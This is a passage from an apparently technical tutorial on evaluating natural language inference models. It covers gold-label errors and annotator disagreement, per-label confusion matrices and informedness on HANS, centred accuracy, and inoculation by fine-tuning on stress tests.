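| Word overlap | Agreement between annotators and the gold label | 91% |
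| Length mismatch | The same | 85% |
| MERGE, SNLI | Variants with a preserved label and fluent wording | 91% |
| MERGE, MNLI | The same | 98–100% |
| Paraphrased sentences | Sentences judged grammatical and close in meaning | 55% |
| Paraphrased pairs | Pairs whose label still held, among those with accepted sentences | 96% |
| Tense and "may" | Agreement between experts and the new label | 76% |

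Williams and colleagues found that a single annotator's label matches the gold label only 88.7 percent of the time on unedited MNLI items. Although the figures for word overlap and length mismatch seem to leave many wrong labels, comparing them with that rate shows that the added tautologies made little difference to people. A better check would mix unedited items into the same batch, so that the same annotators label both kinds.

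In MERGE's final check, all 300 variants kept their label, and the only failures were in fluency. The 91 percent for SNLI therefore understates how reliable the labels are.

Zgreabăn and colleagues contrast their results with an error rate of about 44 percent for Verma and colleagues' paraphrases. Verma and colleagues removed 1,099 of 2,449 sentences (45 percent) based on crowdworkers' judgements, but few of these sentences necessarily had wrong labels. Workers rated how close each paraphrase was to the original on a scale from 0 to 100, and only grammatical paraphrases that scored above 75 were kept. A paraphrase could fail this test by losing a detail that doesn't affect the label. Of the 1,178 pairs that remained, Verma and colleagues removed only 52 (4 percent) because of doubtful labels.

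### How wrong labels affect the drop

Suppose that 95 percent of the original labels and 86 percent of the edited labels are right. A perfect reader, who disagrees with the gold label only when it is wrong, would then score 95 percent on the original items and 86 percent on the edited ones. The accuracy drop would be

95 − 86 = 9 points

even though the reader made no mistakes. A model that is often wrong anyway has less to lose. Let *a* be the share of labels that are right and *t* the share of items on which the model's answer is truly correct. If mistakes in the labels and the model's answers are independent and spread evenly over the wrong options, then

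measured accuracy = *at* + (1 − *a*)(1 − *t*)/2

The last term covers items where the model's prediction happens to match an incorrect gold label. For a model with a true accuracy of 80 percent on both sets, measured accuracy would drop about 6 points, from 76.5 to 70.2 percent.

Label errors on this scale could fully explain a small drop in accuracy, but not the results on the antonym test. The stacked BiLSTM's accuracy fell 59 points, from 74.2 percent on ordinary MNLI items to 15.1 percent on the antonym pairs.

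Discarding mislabeled items from only the edited set creates the opposite problem. If the edited set's labels became 100 percent correct while the original set's stayed at 95 percent, a perfect reader would appear to improve by 5 points, and a model's real 5-point drop would be hidden. Researchers should check the original items too, and remove both versions of an item if either has a wrong label.

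### Wrong labels and real disagreement

The 95 percent for original labels is a reasonable estimate for SNLI and MNLI. Nie, Zhou and Bansal (*What Can We Learn from Collective Human Opinions on Natural Language Inference Data?*, 2020) collected 100 new labels for each validation item whose gold label had only three of the original five votes. Their dataset, ChaosNLI, has 1,514 items from SNLI and 1,599 from matched MNLI. The new majority differed from the gold label on 25 percent of the SNLI items and 32 percent of the MNLI items. If the gold labels with four or five votes are all right, 3.8 percent of SNLI's validation labels and 5.1 percent of MNLI's are wrong.

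However, not every disputed item has a wrong label. One premise describes a woman on a bench wearing headphones, and the hypothesis is "A woman is listening to music". Three of the original five annotators chose entailment, but 93 of the 100 new ones chose neutral, so the old label was probably a mistake. In another item, a person is gliding with a huge parachute, and the hypothesis describes the person as "falling to safety". The new annotators split 50–50 between entailment and neutral. More votes would not settle this label, because people read the scene differently.

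Pavlick and Kwiatkowski (2019), in *Inherent Disagreements in Human Textual Inferences*, tested whether such splits are just noise. Crowdworkers used a slider to rate how likely each hypothesis was, given the premise. After removing unreliable workers, Pavlick and Kwiatkowski had an average of 39 ratings for each of 496 pairs from five datasets. If people shared one opinion and differed only through random error, the ratings should form a single bell curve. For each pair, the researchers fitted a single curve and a mixture that could have several peaks, then tested both on ten held-back ratings. For 20 percent of the pairs, the mixture had a second peak with more than a fifth of the total weight. The mixtures usually predicted the held-back ratings at least as well as the single curve, so the extra peaks were not just overfitting. Most pairs still showed consensus around one answer.

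Missing context does not seem to explain why raters disagree. When Pavlick and Kwiatkowski showed raters a paragraph instead of one sentence, the variance of the ratings rose from 0.41 to 0.56. Some of that increase may come from the extra effort of reading a paragraph.

Vote counts alone don't show whether a minority label is an error or a defensible view, so *VariErr NLI* (Weber-Genzel, Peng and colleagues, 2024) also collected annotators' reasons. Four trained annotators labelled 500 MNLI items from ChaosNLI and wrote a one-sentence explanation for each label they chose. At least a month later, the same annotators judged all the explanations, including their own, without seeing who had written them. A label counted as an error if none of the annotators who chose it still accepted their own explanation.

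In one example, the premise is that a newspaper's price for preprints "might be as low as 5 or 6 cents per piece", and the hypothesis is that they can cost as much as $5. One annotator chose entailment and another chose contradiction, but both later rejected their own reasoning. The two who chose neutral still accepted theirs, because the premise gives no maximum price.

Of the 878 different labels the items had received, 129 were errors by this definition. The other 749 average 1.5 per item, so much of the disagreement remained. *From Ground Truth to Measurement* (2026) uses the same two rounds to separate item difficulty from lasting differences between annotators.

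Persistent disagreement among annotators does not prove that an item has several correct labels. *The Extraordinary Failure of Complement Coercion Crowdsourcing* (2020) describes annotators who disagreed on inference items that usually had only one correct label. The annotators had trouble imagining a situation in which the obvious conclusion would be false.

### Which labels people dispute

Neutral items are the most disputed. Of the SNLI items in ChaosNLI, 677 were originally labeled neutral, 486 entailment and 351 contradiction. For MNLI the numbers are 721, 513 and 365. The three labels are about equally common in the full validation sets, so a neutral label was roughly twice as likely as a contradiction label to get only three votes.

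The new votes raised the number of neutral items by 136 on SNLI but lowered it by 138 on MNLI, where the number of entailments rose by 228. Contradictions became rarer in both. A researcher therefore cannot apply the same correction for doubtful labels to both benchmarks.

In VariErr, annotators withdrew 25 percent of their own contradiction labels and 20 percent of their entailment labels, but only 6 percent of their neutral ones. This differs from the earlier pattern, but the two are compatible because an item can be disputed without anyone having made a mistake. "Neutral" is also easy to defend, since almost any missing detail can justify it. By the majority judgement of the other annotators, who were less lenient, 17 percent of the neutral labels had no valid explanation, compared with 33 percent for entailment and 39 percent for contradiction.

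Edits may change some labels more often than others. A garbled hypothesis no longer clearly follows from the premise or contradicts it, so entailment and contradiction items may become neutral, while neutral items stay neutral. An overall rate of changed labels would not show this difference, so a check should sample each label equally and report a separate rate for each. With 100 items, each rate would rest on only about 33.

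### Language models and the spread of human answers

In *Lost in Inference*, Madaan, Esiobu and colleagues compared the predictions of six language models from the Llama and Mistral families with the 100 human votes per item in ChaosNLI. They measured the difference with the Jensen-Shannon divergence, which is 0 when a model's label probabilities match the shares of human votes and grows as the two distributions move apart. The divergence fell with model size and during training, but even the largest models were much further from the human votes than a second group of people was.

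The largest model, Llama 3.1 405B, was often close to perfect on items where annotators nearly all agreed, but its accuracy fell as they disagreed more. Madaan and colleagues examined 40 of its errors on MNLI and found some ambiguity in every one. In one item, the premise says that Cuba "wouldn't like" being annexed, and the hypothesis calls annexation a great idea. The model answered neutral, as did 31 of the 100 annotators, but the gold label is contradiction. The printed examples all come from ChaosNLI, which contains only disputed items, so they cannot show how common such ambiguity is among the model's errors overall.

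MERGE provides similar evidence from a broader set. All the models with inference training failed on the same 30 of about 9,900 seed items, and 66 percent of those 30 had high label variation. By comparison, ChaosNLI's disputed items make up about 15 percent of the validation data. When every model's answer differs from the gold label, it is worth rechecking the label before calling the item hard.

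### When a human baseline is needed

A single blind check can test the labels and also provide a human baseline, which shows whether people can do the task. To do both, it must cover a random sample, and nobody can have already discarded the items that caused disagreement. Once those items are gone, the annotators' score is uninformative. For example, the volunteers who checked the new 2026 items agree with every remaining label because Talman and Chatzikyriakidis removed all the others.

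A human baseline is most useful when an edit makes the text longer or stranger, because the items may then be harder even if their labels are right. On the length test, annotators' agreement with the gold label was about 4 points below the usual level for MNLI. RoBERTa lost only 2.5 points, so its drop doesn't indicate a special weakness. On the word-overlap test, people did no worse than usual but RoBERTa lost 26 points, so the oddness of the added phrase "and true is true" is not enough to explain RoBERTa's failure.

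The premises in Naik and colleagues' numerical test come from algebra problems, and the hypotheses change a number or add "more than" or "less than". Annotators rated 98 percent of a sample as trivial for people, but the six models scored between 21 and 31 percent, below chance.

People's scores also depend on the quality of the answer key. For ChaosNLI, Nie and colleagues collected another 100 labels from a separate group for each of 200 random items per dataset. The table compares the scores, in percent, of that group's majority answers and two models' answers. The models' scores are for all the ChaosNLI items.

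| | SNLI, old labels | SNLI, new labels | MNLI, old labels | MNLI, new labels |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Second group of people | 77.5 | 94 | 66 | 86 |
| RoBERTa-large | 74.9 | 78.7 | 67.4 | 63.5 |
| Llama 3.1 405B | 64.6 | 67.3 | 64.0 | 69.7 |

RoBERTa-large seems to match people when scored against MNLI's old labels, but it is more than 20 points behind them when scored against the new ones. It had trained on SNLI and MNLI, so it may have learned some of the original annotators' habits along with the task. A model that equals or beats a human baseline on doubtful labels may only be better at predicting which labels those annotators would give.

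The baseline in this table is the majority answer of 100 people, which hides individuals' careless mistakes. Nie and colleagues' workers had passed an entry test, but they still averaged only about 92 percent on control items where more than 95 percent of earlier annotators had agreed. A person who scores 92 percent on a challenge set may therefore have lost the other 8 points through inattention rather than because of hard items or bad labels. Comparing the same people's scores on the original and edited items largely removes this problem, because they should be about equally careless on both.

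## Accuracy label by label

Two models can have the same accuracy on an edited set but make very different mistakes. One may do slightly worse on every label than on the unedited set, while the other does as well as before on two labels and fails on the third. To tell these cases apart, researchers count how often a model gave each answer to the items with each gold label.

### A worked example

In this hypothetical example, a sample has 100 items per label, and an edit adds a negation to each hypothesis without changing any label. The table, called a confusion matrix, counts a model's answers before and after the edit.

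| Gold label | Before: entailment | Before: neutral | Before: contradiction | After: entailment | After: neutral | After: contradiction |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Entailment | 90 | 7 | 3 | 60 | 10 | 30 |
| Neutral | 8 | 85 | 7 | 5 | 75 | 20 |
| Contradiction | 2 | 8 | 90 | 1 | 1 | 98 |
| All answers | 100 | 100 | 100 | 66 | 86 | 148 |

Overall accuracy falls from 265 of 300 items (88.3 percent) to 233 (77.7 percent). It falls by 30 percentage points on entailment and 10 on neutral, but rises by 8 on contradiction, from 90 to 98 percent.

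The edit has not made the model better at recognising contradictions. The model gets more of them right because it now predicts "contradiction" more often, 148 times when there are only 100 contradictions. Precision for that label, the share of "contradiction" predictions that are correct, falls from 90 percent (90/100) to 66 percent (98/148). Precision can also mislead, since for entailment it rises slightly, from 90 to 91 percent (60/66), even though the model now misses 40 of the 100 entailments.

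A measure that combines both kinds of evidence is the share of contradictions that the model labels "contradiction" minus the share of other items that it labels the same way. Statisticians call this informedness, or Youden's index. It is 100 for a perfect model and 0 for one that gives the answer equally often whatever the gold label. In the example it falls:

before: 90 − 10/200 = 90 − 5 = 85 points

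after: 98 − 50/200 = 98 − 25 = 73 points

So the model has become worse at telling contradictions from other items while labelling more of them correctly.

After the edit, false contradictions rise from 10 to 50, while all other errors together fall from 25 to 17. This pattern suggests that the edit did more than make the sentences harder to read, which would probably have lowered accuracy on every label. A 10-point loss on one label is about the smallest one can reliably detect with 100 items, but the 30-point loss on entailment is far too large to be due to chance.

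### HANS

On one well-known challenge set, overall accuracy hides almost everything of interest. McCoy, Pavlick and Linzen (2019), in *Right for the Wrong Reasons*, built HANS (Heuristic Analysis for NLI Systems) to test for three rules of thumb that a model might learn from MNLI:

- Lexical overlap: a premise entails any hypothesis made of its words. This fails for "The doctor was paid by the actor" and "The doctor paid the actor".
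- Subsequence: a premise entails any unbroken string of its words. This fails for "The doctor near the actor danced" and "The actor danced".
- Constituent: a premise entails any complete grammatical unit within it, such as a clause. This fails for "If the artist slept, the actor ran" and "The artist slept".

These rules usually work on MNLI. McCoy and colleagues found 2,158 training pairs that support the overlap rule and only 261 that contradict it. In 133 of those, the premise contains a negation that the hypothesis lacks, as with the premise "I don't care" and the hypothesis "I care". A model could learn negation as an exception and keep the overlap rule for everything else.

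McCoy and colleagues generated the 30,000 items in HANS from 30 templates rather than from validation data. Half of the templates produce entailed hypotheses and half produce non-entailed ones. Using templates let them choose words that make sense in either order and avoid pairs like "The student read the book" and "The book read the student", where the hypothesis is absurd whatever the premise. They used only two labels, "entailment" and "non-entailment", because some hypotheses could reasonably be called either neutral or a contradiction. For example, if the judge helped the actor, the actor may or may not have helped the judge. They counted either answer from a model as "non-entailment".

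The table shows accuracy in percent for four models trained on MNLI. SPINN is a network that combines words by following a sentence's grammatical tree. The last column is the average of the six HANS scores.

| Model | MNLI | Entailed: overlap | Entailed: subsequence | Entailed: constituent | Not entailed: overlap | Not entailed: subsequence | Not entailed: constituent | HANS overall |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
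| Decomposable Attention Model | 72 | 99 | 100 | 97 | 1 | 2 | 3 | 50 |
| ESIM | 77 | 98 | 100 | 99 | 1 | 2 | 1 | 50 |
| SPINN | 67 | 96 | 96 | 93 | 2 | 6 | 11 | 51 |
| BERT | 84 | 95 | 99 | 98 | 16 | 4 | 16 | 55 |

The models answered "entailment" almost every time on HANS, though from the last column alone they might seem to be guessing. They don't do this on MNLI, where always answering "entailment" would be right about a third of the time, so something about the HANS items must prompt it. The obvious candidate is that every HANS hypothesis consists of words from its premise.

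The scores don't establish which of the three rules a model follows, because a hypothesis that repeats a string of words from the premise also overlaps with it. The Decomposable Attention Model is the only exception. It has no access to word order, so overlap is the only one of the three rules it could be using.

People find HANS harder than MNLI, but unlike the models, they are about equally accurate on both labels. The 95 crowdworkers who passed all the control questions averaged 76 percent (75 percent on entailed items and 77 percent on the rest), compared with 92 percent on MNLI in an earlier study. McCoy and colleagues excluded 105 others. Three linguists averaged 97 percent. The difficulty of the sentences therefore doesn't explain why nearly all the models' errors were on one label.

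### Why the two halves belong together

On a set with two labels, informedness takes a simple form:

informedness = accuracy on entailed items + accuracy on non-entailed items − 100

A model that always answers "entailment" scores 100 percent on the entailed items and 0 percent on the non-entailed items, so its informedness (the sum of the two accuracies minus 100 percent) is 0. A model that ignores the sentences and answers "entailment" at random three times out of four scores 75 and 25 percent, and its informedness is also 0. Even a score of 67 percent on the non-entailed items can come from guessing evenly among the three MNLI labels, because two of the three count as "non-entailment". The same guessing scores 33 percent on the entailed items.

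BERT's informedness is 11 points on overlap, 3 on subsequences and 14 on constituents, compared with 52 for the crowdworkers over the whole set. Its highest accuracy on any non-entailed overlap template is 39 percent, on pairs such as "The doctors saw the presidents and the tourists" and "The presidents saw the tourists". But its lowest accuracy on any entailed template, 77 percent, is on sentences of the same form, such as "The secretaries saw the scientists and the actors" and "The secretaries saw the actors". Its informedness on these sentences is only 16 points. Much of the 39 percent therefore reflects a tendency to answer "non-entailment" more often when a sentence contains "and".

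BERT recognised about half the time that a clause beginning with a word like "if" or "unless" need not be true, and it still accepted every clause that followed a word like "because". Its informedness was therefore about 50 points, so it had learned something about these words.

The same trade-off appears across models. *Linear Connectivity Reveals Generalization Strategies* (Juneja, Bansal and colleagues, 2022) compared BERT models trained on MNLI that differed only in their random seed, which is enough to make HANS scores vary widely. For all three rules, models with higher accuracy on the non-entailed items tended to have lower accuracy on the entailed ones.

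Some gains may still be real, since a small loss on one half can accompany a large gain on the other. Models that did better on non-entailed overlap items also tended to do better on MNLI, which suggests a real improvement. But on constituents, the models that avoided the rule tended to do worse on MNLI. Juneja and colleagues conjecture that these models had failed to learn sentence structure, so they couldn't be misled by clauses they didn't recognise.

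Reporting only the non-entailed half can therefore make a training method look better than it is. *UNMASK* (2026) compares several methods meant to reduce a model's reliance on shortcuts. Ordinary BERT scored 10, 1 and 5 percent on the three non-entailed parts, and the most successful method raised these scores to 55, 19 and 35 percent. Accuracy on the whole of HANS rose from 52.4 to 65.0 percent, so informedness rose from about 5 to 30 points, a clear gain. The paper reports accuracy above 97 percent on entailed items for this method, but its other figures imply about 93.5 percent, which means the method lost a modest amount of accuracy on those items. LEACE, a method that erases information about a chosen feature from a model's internal representations, also scored well on the non-entailed items, but its accuracy on the entailed items was only 72 percent for BERT and 59 percent for RoBERTa.

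Even a rise in informedness can come from a change in how readily a model gives a particular answer. In *When Does Meaning Backfire?*, Min, Yang and Wein (2025) gave GPT-4o each sentence along with a graph of its meaning, which records who does what to whom. GPT-4o's accuracy rose from 82 to 87 percent on HANS but fell from 91 to 75 percent on MNLI. They traced both changes to GPT-4o answering "non-entailment" more often, and argued that the graphs exaggerate small differences in wording.

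GPT-4o could already distinguish most of the entailment items in HANS from the non-entailment items, but it apparently answered "entailment" too often. Answering "non-entailment" more often can therefore raise its accuracy on HANS without any improvement in reasoning. A model that couldn't distinguish the two kinds of item would gain nothing from this change, because it would lose as much accuracy on the entailment half of HANS as it gained on the non-entailment half.

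### A breakdown that refuted a guess

The confusion matrix in the worked example comes from a model that treats negation as a sign of contradiction. Naik and colleagues had reason to expect the same pattern on their negation test, which adds "and false is not true" to each hypothesis. In the ordinary errors they had studied beforehand, words like "no" and "not" seemed to have led a model to predict contradiction.

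All the models wrongly labelled more items "neutral" than they did on the unedited data. Entailment and neutral items wrongly labelled "contradiction" were no more common than before. Without this count of errors by label, the average drop of 23 points would have looked like good evidence that the models equate "not" with contradiction.

Naik and colleagues don't give the counts for the negation test. For the word-overlap test, which adds "and true is true", they give false neutrals as a share of all errors. Multiplying by the error rate turns this into a share of all items, which is easier to compare because the number of errors also changed. The results for four of the six models, in percent of matched items, are:

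| Model | False neutrals, unedited | False neutrals, edited | Other errors, unedited | Other errors, edited |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Stacked BiLSTM | 9 | 23 | 17 | 30 |
| BiLSTM that also reads characters | 9 | 35 | 18 | 6 |
| Simple BiLSTM | 11 | 36 | 18 | 7 |
| Bag of words | 12 | 35 | 24 | 12 |

The added phrase made the last three models predict "neutral" much more often, while their other errors fell by half or more. For the stacked BiLSTM, however, nearly half of the additional errors were something other than a wrong "neutral" prediction.

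On the tests of antonyms and numbers, the same models tended to answer "entailment" wrongly. On matched antonym pairs, an average of 86 percent of their errors were false entailments. Precision is uninformative on this test because every pair is a contradiction, so any model that ever answers "contradiction" has a precision of 100 percent. On the numerical test, the best and worst models shared 4,337 errors, and in 78 percent of them they had labelled a neutral or contradictory hypothesis "entailment". Most of the rest were entailments containing "more than" or "less than" that they had labelled "contradiction". Models can score below chance because the surface features point to the wrong label.

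Naik and colleagues suggest that the models associate "more than" and "less than" with contradiction because crowdworkers often used these phrases to write false sentences. This explanation is plausible, but they did not test it.

The models tended to predict "entailment" when the hypothesis repeated most of the premise, and "neutral" when an added phrase made the sentences less alike. Both tendencies are consistent with reliance on shared words, which Naik and colleagues consider more important here than negation.

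### Answer preference and centred accuracy

Some models favour one answer whatever the input, and damaged text can strengthen this preference. In the experiments by Talman and Chatzikyriakidis, Muse Glimmer 30B gave its most common answer to 63 percent of intact MNLI items and to 96 percent of items with the nouns removed. A model that gives almost every item the same answer may still encode useful information about each item that its answers don't show.

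Centred accuracy is a way to look for that information. A language model gives each possible answer a score, in this case the logarithm of its probability. For each answer, Talman and Chatzikyriakidis subtract its average score over the whole test:

centred score = score for this item − average score for the same answer over all items

They then take the answer with the highest centred score. The method does not use the gold labels. In the following invented example, the model strongly prefers "neutral":

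| | Entailment | Neutral | Contradiction |
|---|---|---|---|
| Average score over all items | −2.0 | −0.5 | −2.5 |
| Score for one item | −1.0 | −0.6 | −3.0 |
| Centred score | +1.0 | −0.1 | −0.5 |

The model's ordinary answer to this item is "neutral", but it assigns entailment a much higher probability here than it usually does, so the centred answer is "entailment".

The correction made a large difference for DeepSeek-V4-Pro. Without nouns, this model gave the same answer to 87 percent of MNLI items. By its ordinary answers, it kept only 22 percent of its above-chance performance. After centring, the figure was 49 percent. Other results show that a strong preference does not always hide much information:

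| Model and benchmark | Share of the most common answer, intact → no nouns | Drop in ordinary accuracy | Drop in centred accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o, MNLI | 38 → 65 | 28.2 | 20.9 |
| OLMo 3 32B, MNLI | 38 → 44 | 19.5 | 17.5 |
| Muse Glimmer 30B, MNLI | 63 → 96 | 31.9 | 25.7 |
| Qwen3.8-27B, RTE | 51 → 90 | 35.7 | 25.3 |
| Muse Glimmer 30B, ANLI round 1 | 56 → 97 | 31.7 | 29.9 |

Muse Glimmer gave nearly all items the same answer on both MNLI and ANLI. Centring recovered about 6 points of accuracy on MNLI but less than 2 on ANLI, where the missing nouns had apparently left the model with little usable information.

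Centring removes only a constant preference for a label. If a shortcut makes a model favour "entailment" for some items and "neutral" for others, centring does not correct this. The method also works best with balanced labels. If most items in a set are neutral, a good model should give "neutral" a higher average score, and centring would remove part of that correct tendency. Centring also requires the model's scores, which Talman and Chatzikyriakidis could not get for Mistral Large 3 or Grok 4.7. People who use a model receive its ordinary answers, so ordinary accuracy is more relevant to them.

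A published score can suggest that a model gave the same answer to every item. In 2022, Talman, Apidianaki and colleagues reported that RoBERTa scored 47.3 percent on RTE after training on text without nouns. Talman and Chatzikyriakidis point out that this equals the share of entailment items in RTE's development set, 131 of 277, and conclude that the model had probably answered "entailment" every time. The 2022 paper also reports exactly 47.3 percent on both intact items and items without nouns, as expected if the model's answer never changed. When Talman and Chatzikyriakidis repeated the training three times, the model averaged 62.9 percent on intact items and 56.7 percent on items without nouns. The published score is therefore probably the result of a failed training run and provides little evidence about the effect of removing nouns.

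### Figures and the explanations attached to them

Papers that report accuracy for each label often explain why one label is harder than another, and the explanation may have much less support than the figures. Lunder (2025), in *Tree Matching Networks for Natural Language Inference*, trained two networks of similar size on SNLI. One, a small version of BERT with added connections between the two sentences, answered "entailment" to all 9,960 test items. Its accuracy of 35.38 percent is exactly the share of test items labelled entailment. The other network, which used the sentences' grammatical trees, reached 75.2 percent. Lunder describes this as 2.1 times the performance of the first, but the first had learned nothing about the labels. Comparing the versions without connections between the sentences is fairer, and there the tree network scored 57.6 percent and the BERT-style network 45.8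 percent.

The confusion matrix of the better tree network is more interesting:

| Gold label | Answered entailment | Answered neutral | Answered contradiction | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Entailment | 2,784 | 604 | 136 | 79% |
| Neutral | 498 | 2,086 | 625 | 65% |
| Contradiction | 105 | 502 | 2,620 | 81% |

Each label has more than 3,000 items, enough to be sure that the network did worst on neutral ones. It answered "neutral" 3,192 times in total, and 3,209 items were neutral, so it wasn't avoiding the label. Lunder attributes the weakness to the "inherent difficulty" of a label defined by the absence of a clear relation. That may be right, as people also disagree most about neutral items.

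The network's design could also explain why accuracy is lowest on neutral items. The network reduces each pair of sentences to one similarity score. A score above 0.33 means entailment, one below −0.33 means contradiction, and anything between is neutral. A small error can push a neutral item over either boundary, but an entailment or contradiction item over only one, so neutral could come last even if its items were no harder. The matrix is consistent with this explanation, because only 241 of the 2,470 errors confuse entailment with contradiction. In one phase of training, Lunder also gave neutral a weight of only 0.15, compared with 0.55 for entailment and 0.30 for contradiction. Using equal weights and tuned boundaries would test whether neutral items are harder in themselves.

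The method for turning a model's output into a label can have an even larger effect. Huang (2026), in *Atomic-SNLI*, splits each hypothesis into simple facts, has a model judge them one at a time, and combines the results. "Men are throwing books and talking outside in a courtyard", for instance, becomes three facts. Under a strict rule, the hypothesis is an entailment only if every fact is one, and a contradiction if any fact is. Under a softer rule, Huang adds up the probabilities for each label over all the facts and picks the largest total. For the 149 hypotheses with three facts, the same model gave these results, in percent:

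| Measure | Strict rule | Summed probabilities |
|---|---|---|
| Accuracy on entailment | 21 | 45 |
| Accuracy on neutral | 87 | 95 |
| Accuracy on contradiction | 100 | 86 |
| Precision of "contradiction" | 71 | 86 |

The model judges the individual facts the same way in both columns, so the differences come only from the rule. A perfect score on contradictions is easier to reach when one contradicted fact is enough to determine the label.

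Huang had seen a similar pattern in an existing model and suggested that such models "over-predict contradiction" because of what they learned from their training data. Huang did not test this, but the published figures for the new model are enough to reconstruct its whole confusion matrix, which allows a partial check. Under the strict rule, the model labelled 6 of the 29 entailed hypotheses correctly, 15 as neutral and 8 as contradictions. Over-predicting contradiction therefore does not explain most of the missed entailments.

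The strictness of the rule is not a full explanation either. The model was right on about 91 percent of entailed hypotheses that contain a single fact. If it did equally well on each of three facts, and its errors were independent, it would get all three right about 75 percent of the time:

0.91³ ≈ 0.75

Its 21 percent is far lower, even allowing for the small number of items. Perhaps splitting a hypothesis sometimes produces a fact that the premise doesn't support. People could check this by labelling each fact separately.

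### What the counts leave open

A confusion matrix can show where a model's errors fall and whether it is biased toward one label, but different causes can produce the same matrix. For example, the models in Naik and colleagues' tests may have wrongly answered "neutral" because the added tautology lowered the share of words common to both sentences. Or they may have done so because nothing in the premise supports the tautology, which is a sensible reason to doubt other hypotheses, but a tautology is true without support. To distinguish these explanations, a researcher could keep the overlap high by building the tautology from the premise's own words, such as "and a dog is a dog" when the premise mentions a dog. If the false neutrals then disappeared, the loss of shared words would be the better explanation.

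Correct answers are just as ambiguous. The four models that McCoy and colleagues tested labelled nearly all the entailed HANS items correctly. A model could do this by working out what each sentence means or by only checking that the words match. The non-entailed items distinguish the two methods because matching words gives the wrong answer there. Without such items, even 100 percent accuracy on a label is no evidence that a model drew the inference.

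## Further training and repeated runs as tests of why accuracy fell

A model may do badly on an edited set because it cannot learn to handle such items, or because its training data contained nothing like them. Error counts by label do not separate the two explanations, but a little more training might. Liu and colleagues call their method "inoculation by fine-tuning", because the model gets a small dose of the data that defeated it. The procedure is to

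1. train a model on ordinary data and measure its accuracy on the original and the challenge test sets;
2. continue training on a few challenge items, at most 1,000, that are not in the challenge test set;
3. stop when accuracy on the original validation data has not improved for five epochs;
4. measure accuracy on both test sets again.

The result depends on how much of the original gap the training removes:

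share of gap closed = (challenge accuracy after − challenge accuracy before) / (original accuracy before − challenge accuracy before)

If a model scores 75 percent on the original items and 50 percent on the challenge items, and training raises the second figure to 73, it has closed 23/25 or 92 percent of the gap. Liu and colleagues distinguish three outcomes:

- The gap closes and accuracy on the original items holds. The training data probably lacked variety, and the model could cope once it had seen a few examples.
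- Neither score changes. The model itself probably has a weakness that a little exposure cannot repair.
- Accuracy on the original items falls, whatever happens on the challenge items. The two sets conflict in some way, for example because they have different label mixes or because a clue that works in one misleads in the other.

### What a hundred items repaired

Liu and colleagues applied the method to five of Naik and colleagues' stress tests, using ESIM and the Decomposable Attention Model. On the word-overlap and negation tests, ESIM closed more than 90 percent of the gap after further training on just 100 edited items, less than 0.03 percent of the size of MNLI's training data, and it stayed accurate on ordinary items. A model that recovers after so little training was clearly capable of giving the right answers, but what it learned is still unknown.

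Further training closed little of the gap for either model on the spelling and length tests. A version of ESIM that also took individual characters as input did no better on misspelled words. Liu and colleagues attribute these results to a weakness in the models, but other explanations are possible. ESIM had lost only 2.5 points on the length test, and human annotators' agreement with the gold labels was about 4 points lower there than usual, so there may have been nothing to fix. Nearly every item in the spelling test has a different typo, whereas every item in the negation test ends with the same phrase, so a thousand items may teach a model to handle that phrase but not misspelling in general. RoBERTa lost less than 5 points on the same spelling test without any such training, so the weakness isn't common to all neural networks.

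For each number of training items, Liu and colleagues tried several learning rates (how far each training step changes the model) and reported the one with the best challenge score. This slightly exaggerates how well some gaps closed, but it makes the gaps that stayed open more convincing.

### How training "solved" the numerical test

Training on 100 items closed the whole gap on the numerical test for ESIM, and 750 items closed it for the Decomposable Attention Model, but both models became substantially less accurate on ordinary MNLI items. ESIM is unlikely to have learned to reason about quantities from 100 examples, and the way Naik and colleagues built the test suggests a simpler explanation for the improvement.

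Few MNLI items involve quantities, so they took their premises from AQuA-RAT, a collection of algebra word problems. They discarded problems that had no numerical answer or needed a long solution, split the rest into sentences, and kept about 40,000 sentences with a number in them. Requiring a named person, place or organisation left about 2,500. One of these says that Tim has 350 pounds of cement. A program then made one pair per label from each premise:

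- For entailment, it changed a number and put "more than" or "less than" in front so that the hypothesis was true, as in "Tim has less than 750 pounds".
- For contradiction, it either changed a number without adding a phrase, or added "more than" or "less than" to an unchanged number.
- For neutral, it swapped the two sentences of the entailment pair. Knowing that Tim has less than 750 pounds doesn't settle whether he has 350.

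The result was 7,596 pairs, with exactly 2,532 per label. Liu and colleagues found that three rules about the added phrase label most of them correctly:

| Where "more than" or "less than" occurs | Answer | Pairs | Correct |
|---|---|---|---|
| In neither sentence | Contradiction | 1,235 | 1,235 |
| In the premise | Neutral | 2,664 | 2,532 |
| Only in the hypothesis | Entailment | 3,697 | 2,466 |

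6,233 / 7,596 ≈ 82.1 percent

(Liu and colleagues print the last two rules with the premise and hypothesis exchanged, which does not fit Naik and colleagues' recipe. The accuracy is the same either way.)

None of these rules uses the numbers. Most of the remaining errors would disappear with one more rule, which predicts contradiction if the number after "more than" or "less than" also appears in the premise. The recipe never combines a changed number with the wrong phrase, as in "Tim has more than 750 pounds", so a model rarely needs to compare 750 with 350. Having the same number of examples for each label did not prevent this shortcut.

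The rules may also explain why ordinary accuracy fell. Most MNLI pairs presumably contain neither phrase, so a model that had learned the rule in the first row would label far too many of them as contradictions.

Further training is uninformative when every pair in the challenge set has the same gold label. Every pair in Naik and colleagues' antonym test is a contradiction, so a model trained on these pairs can learn to answer "contradiction" every time. It would then score 100 percent on the challenge set and about a third on MNLI, whether or not it knows any antonyms. Li and colleagues' tense edits, which are all labeled neutral, would cause the same problem. A researcher could avoid it by mixing in similar pairs with other labels, such as pairs in which a synonym replaces the original word.

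### Learning the edit instead of the ability

Before Liu and colleagues published their method, Naik and colleagues had tried much more extensive training. They copied every MNLI training item, added "and false is not true" to the hypothesis of each copy, and retrained two models on the originals and copies. They then tested the models on items containing that phrase and on items containing a new one, "green is not red". The table gives accuracy in percent on matched items.

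| Test items | Simple BiLSTM, before | Simple BiLSTM, after | Stacked BiLSTM, before | Stacked BiLSTM, after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Unedited | 70.2 | 70.2 | 74.2 | 66.6 |
| "false is not true" | 51.4 | 68.9 | 39.5 | 49.3 |
| "green is not red" | – | 49.0 | – | 49.9 |

After retraining, the simple BiLSTM closed 93 percent of its accuracy gap on the phrase it had trained on and lost no accuracy on ordinary items. By Liu and colleagues' criteria, this would point to a lack of variety in the training data. But the model scored only 49.0 percent on the new phrase, less than it had scored on the old one before retraining. It had learned to ignore a particular string of words but had not learned to ignore irrelevant true statements in general, as a person can.

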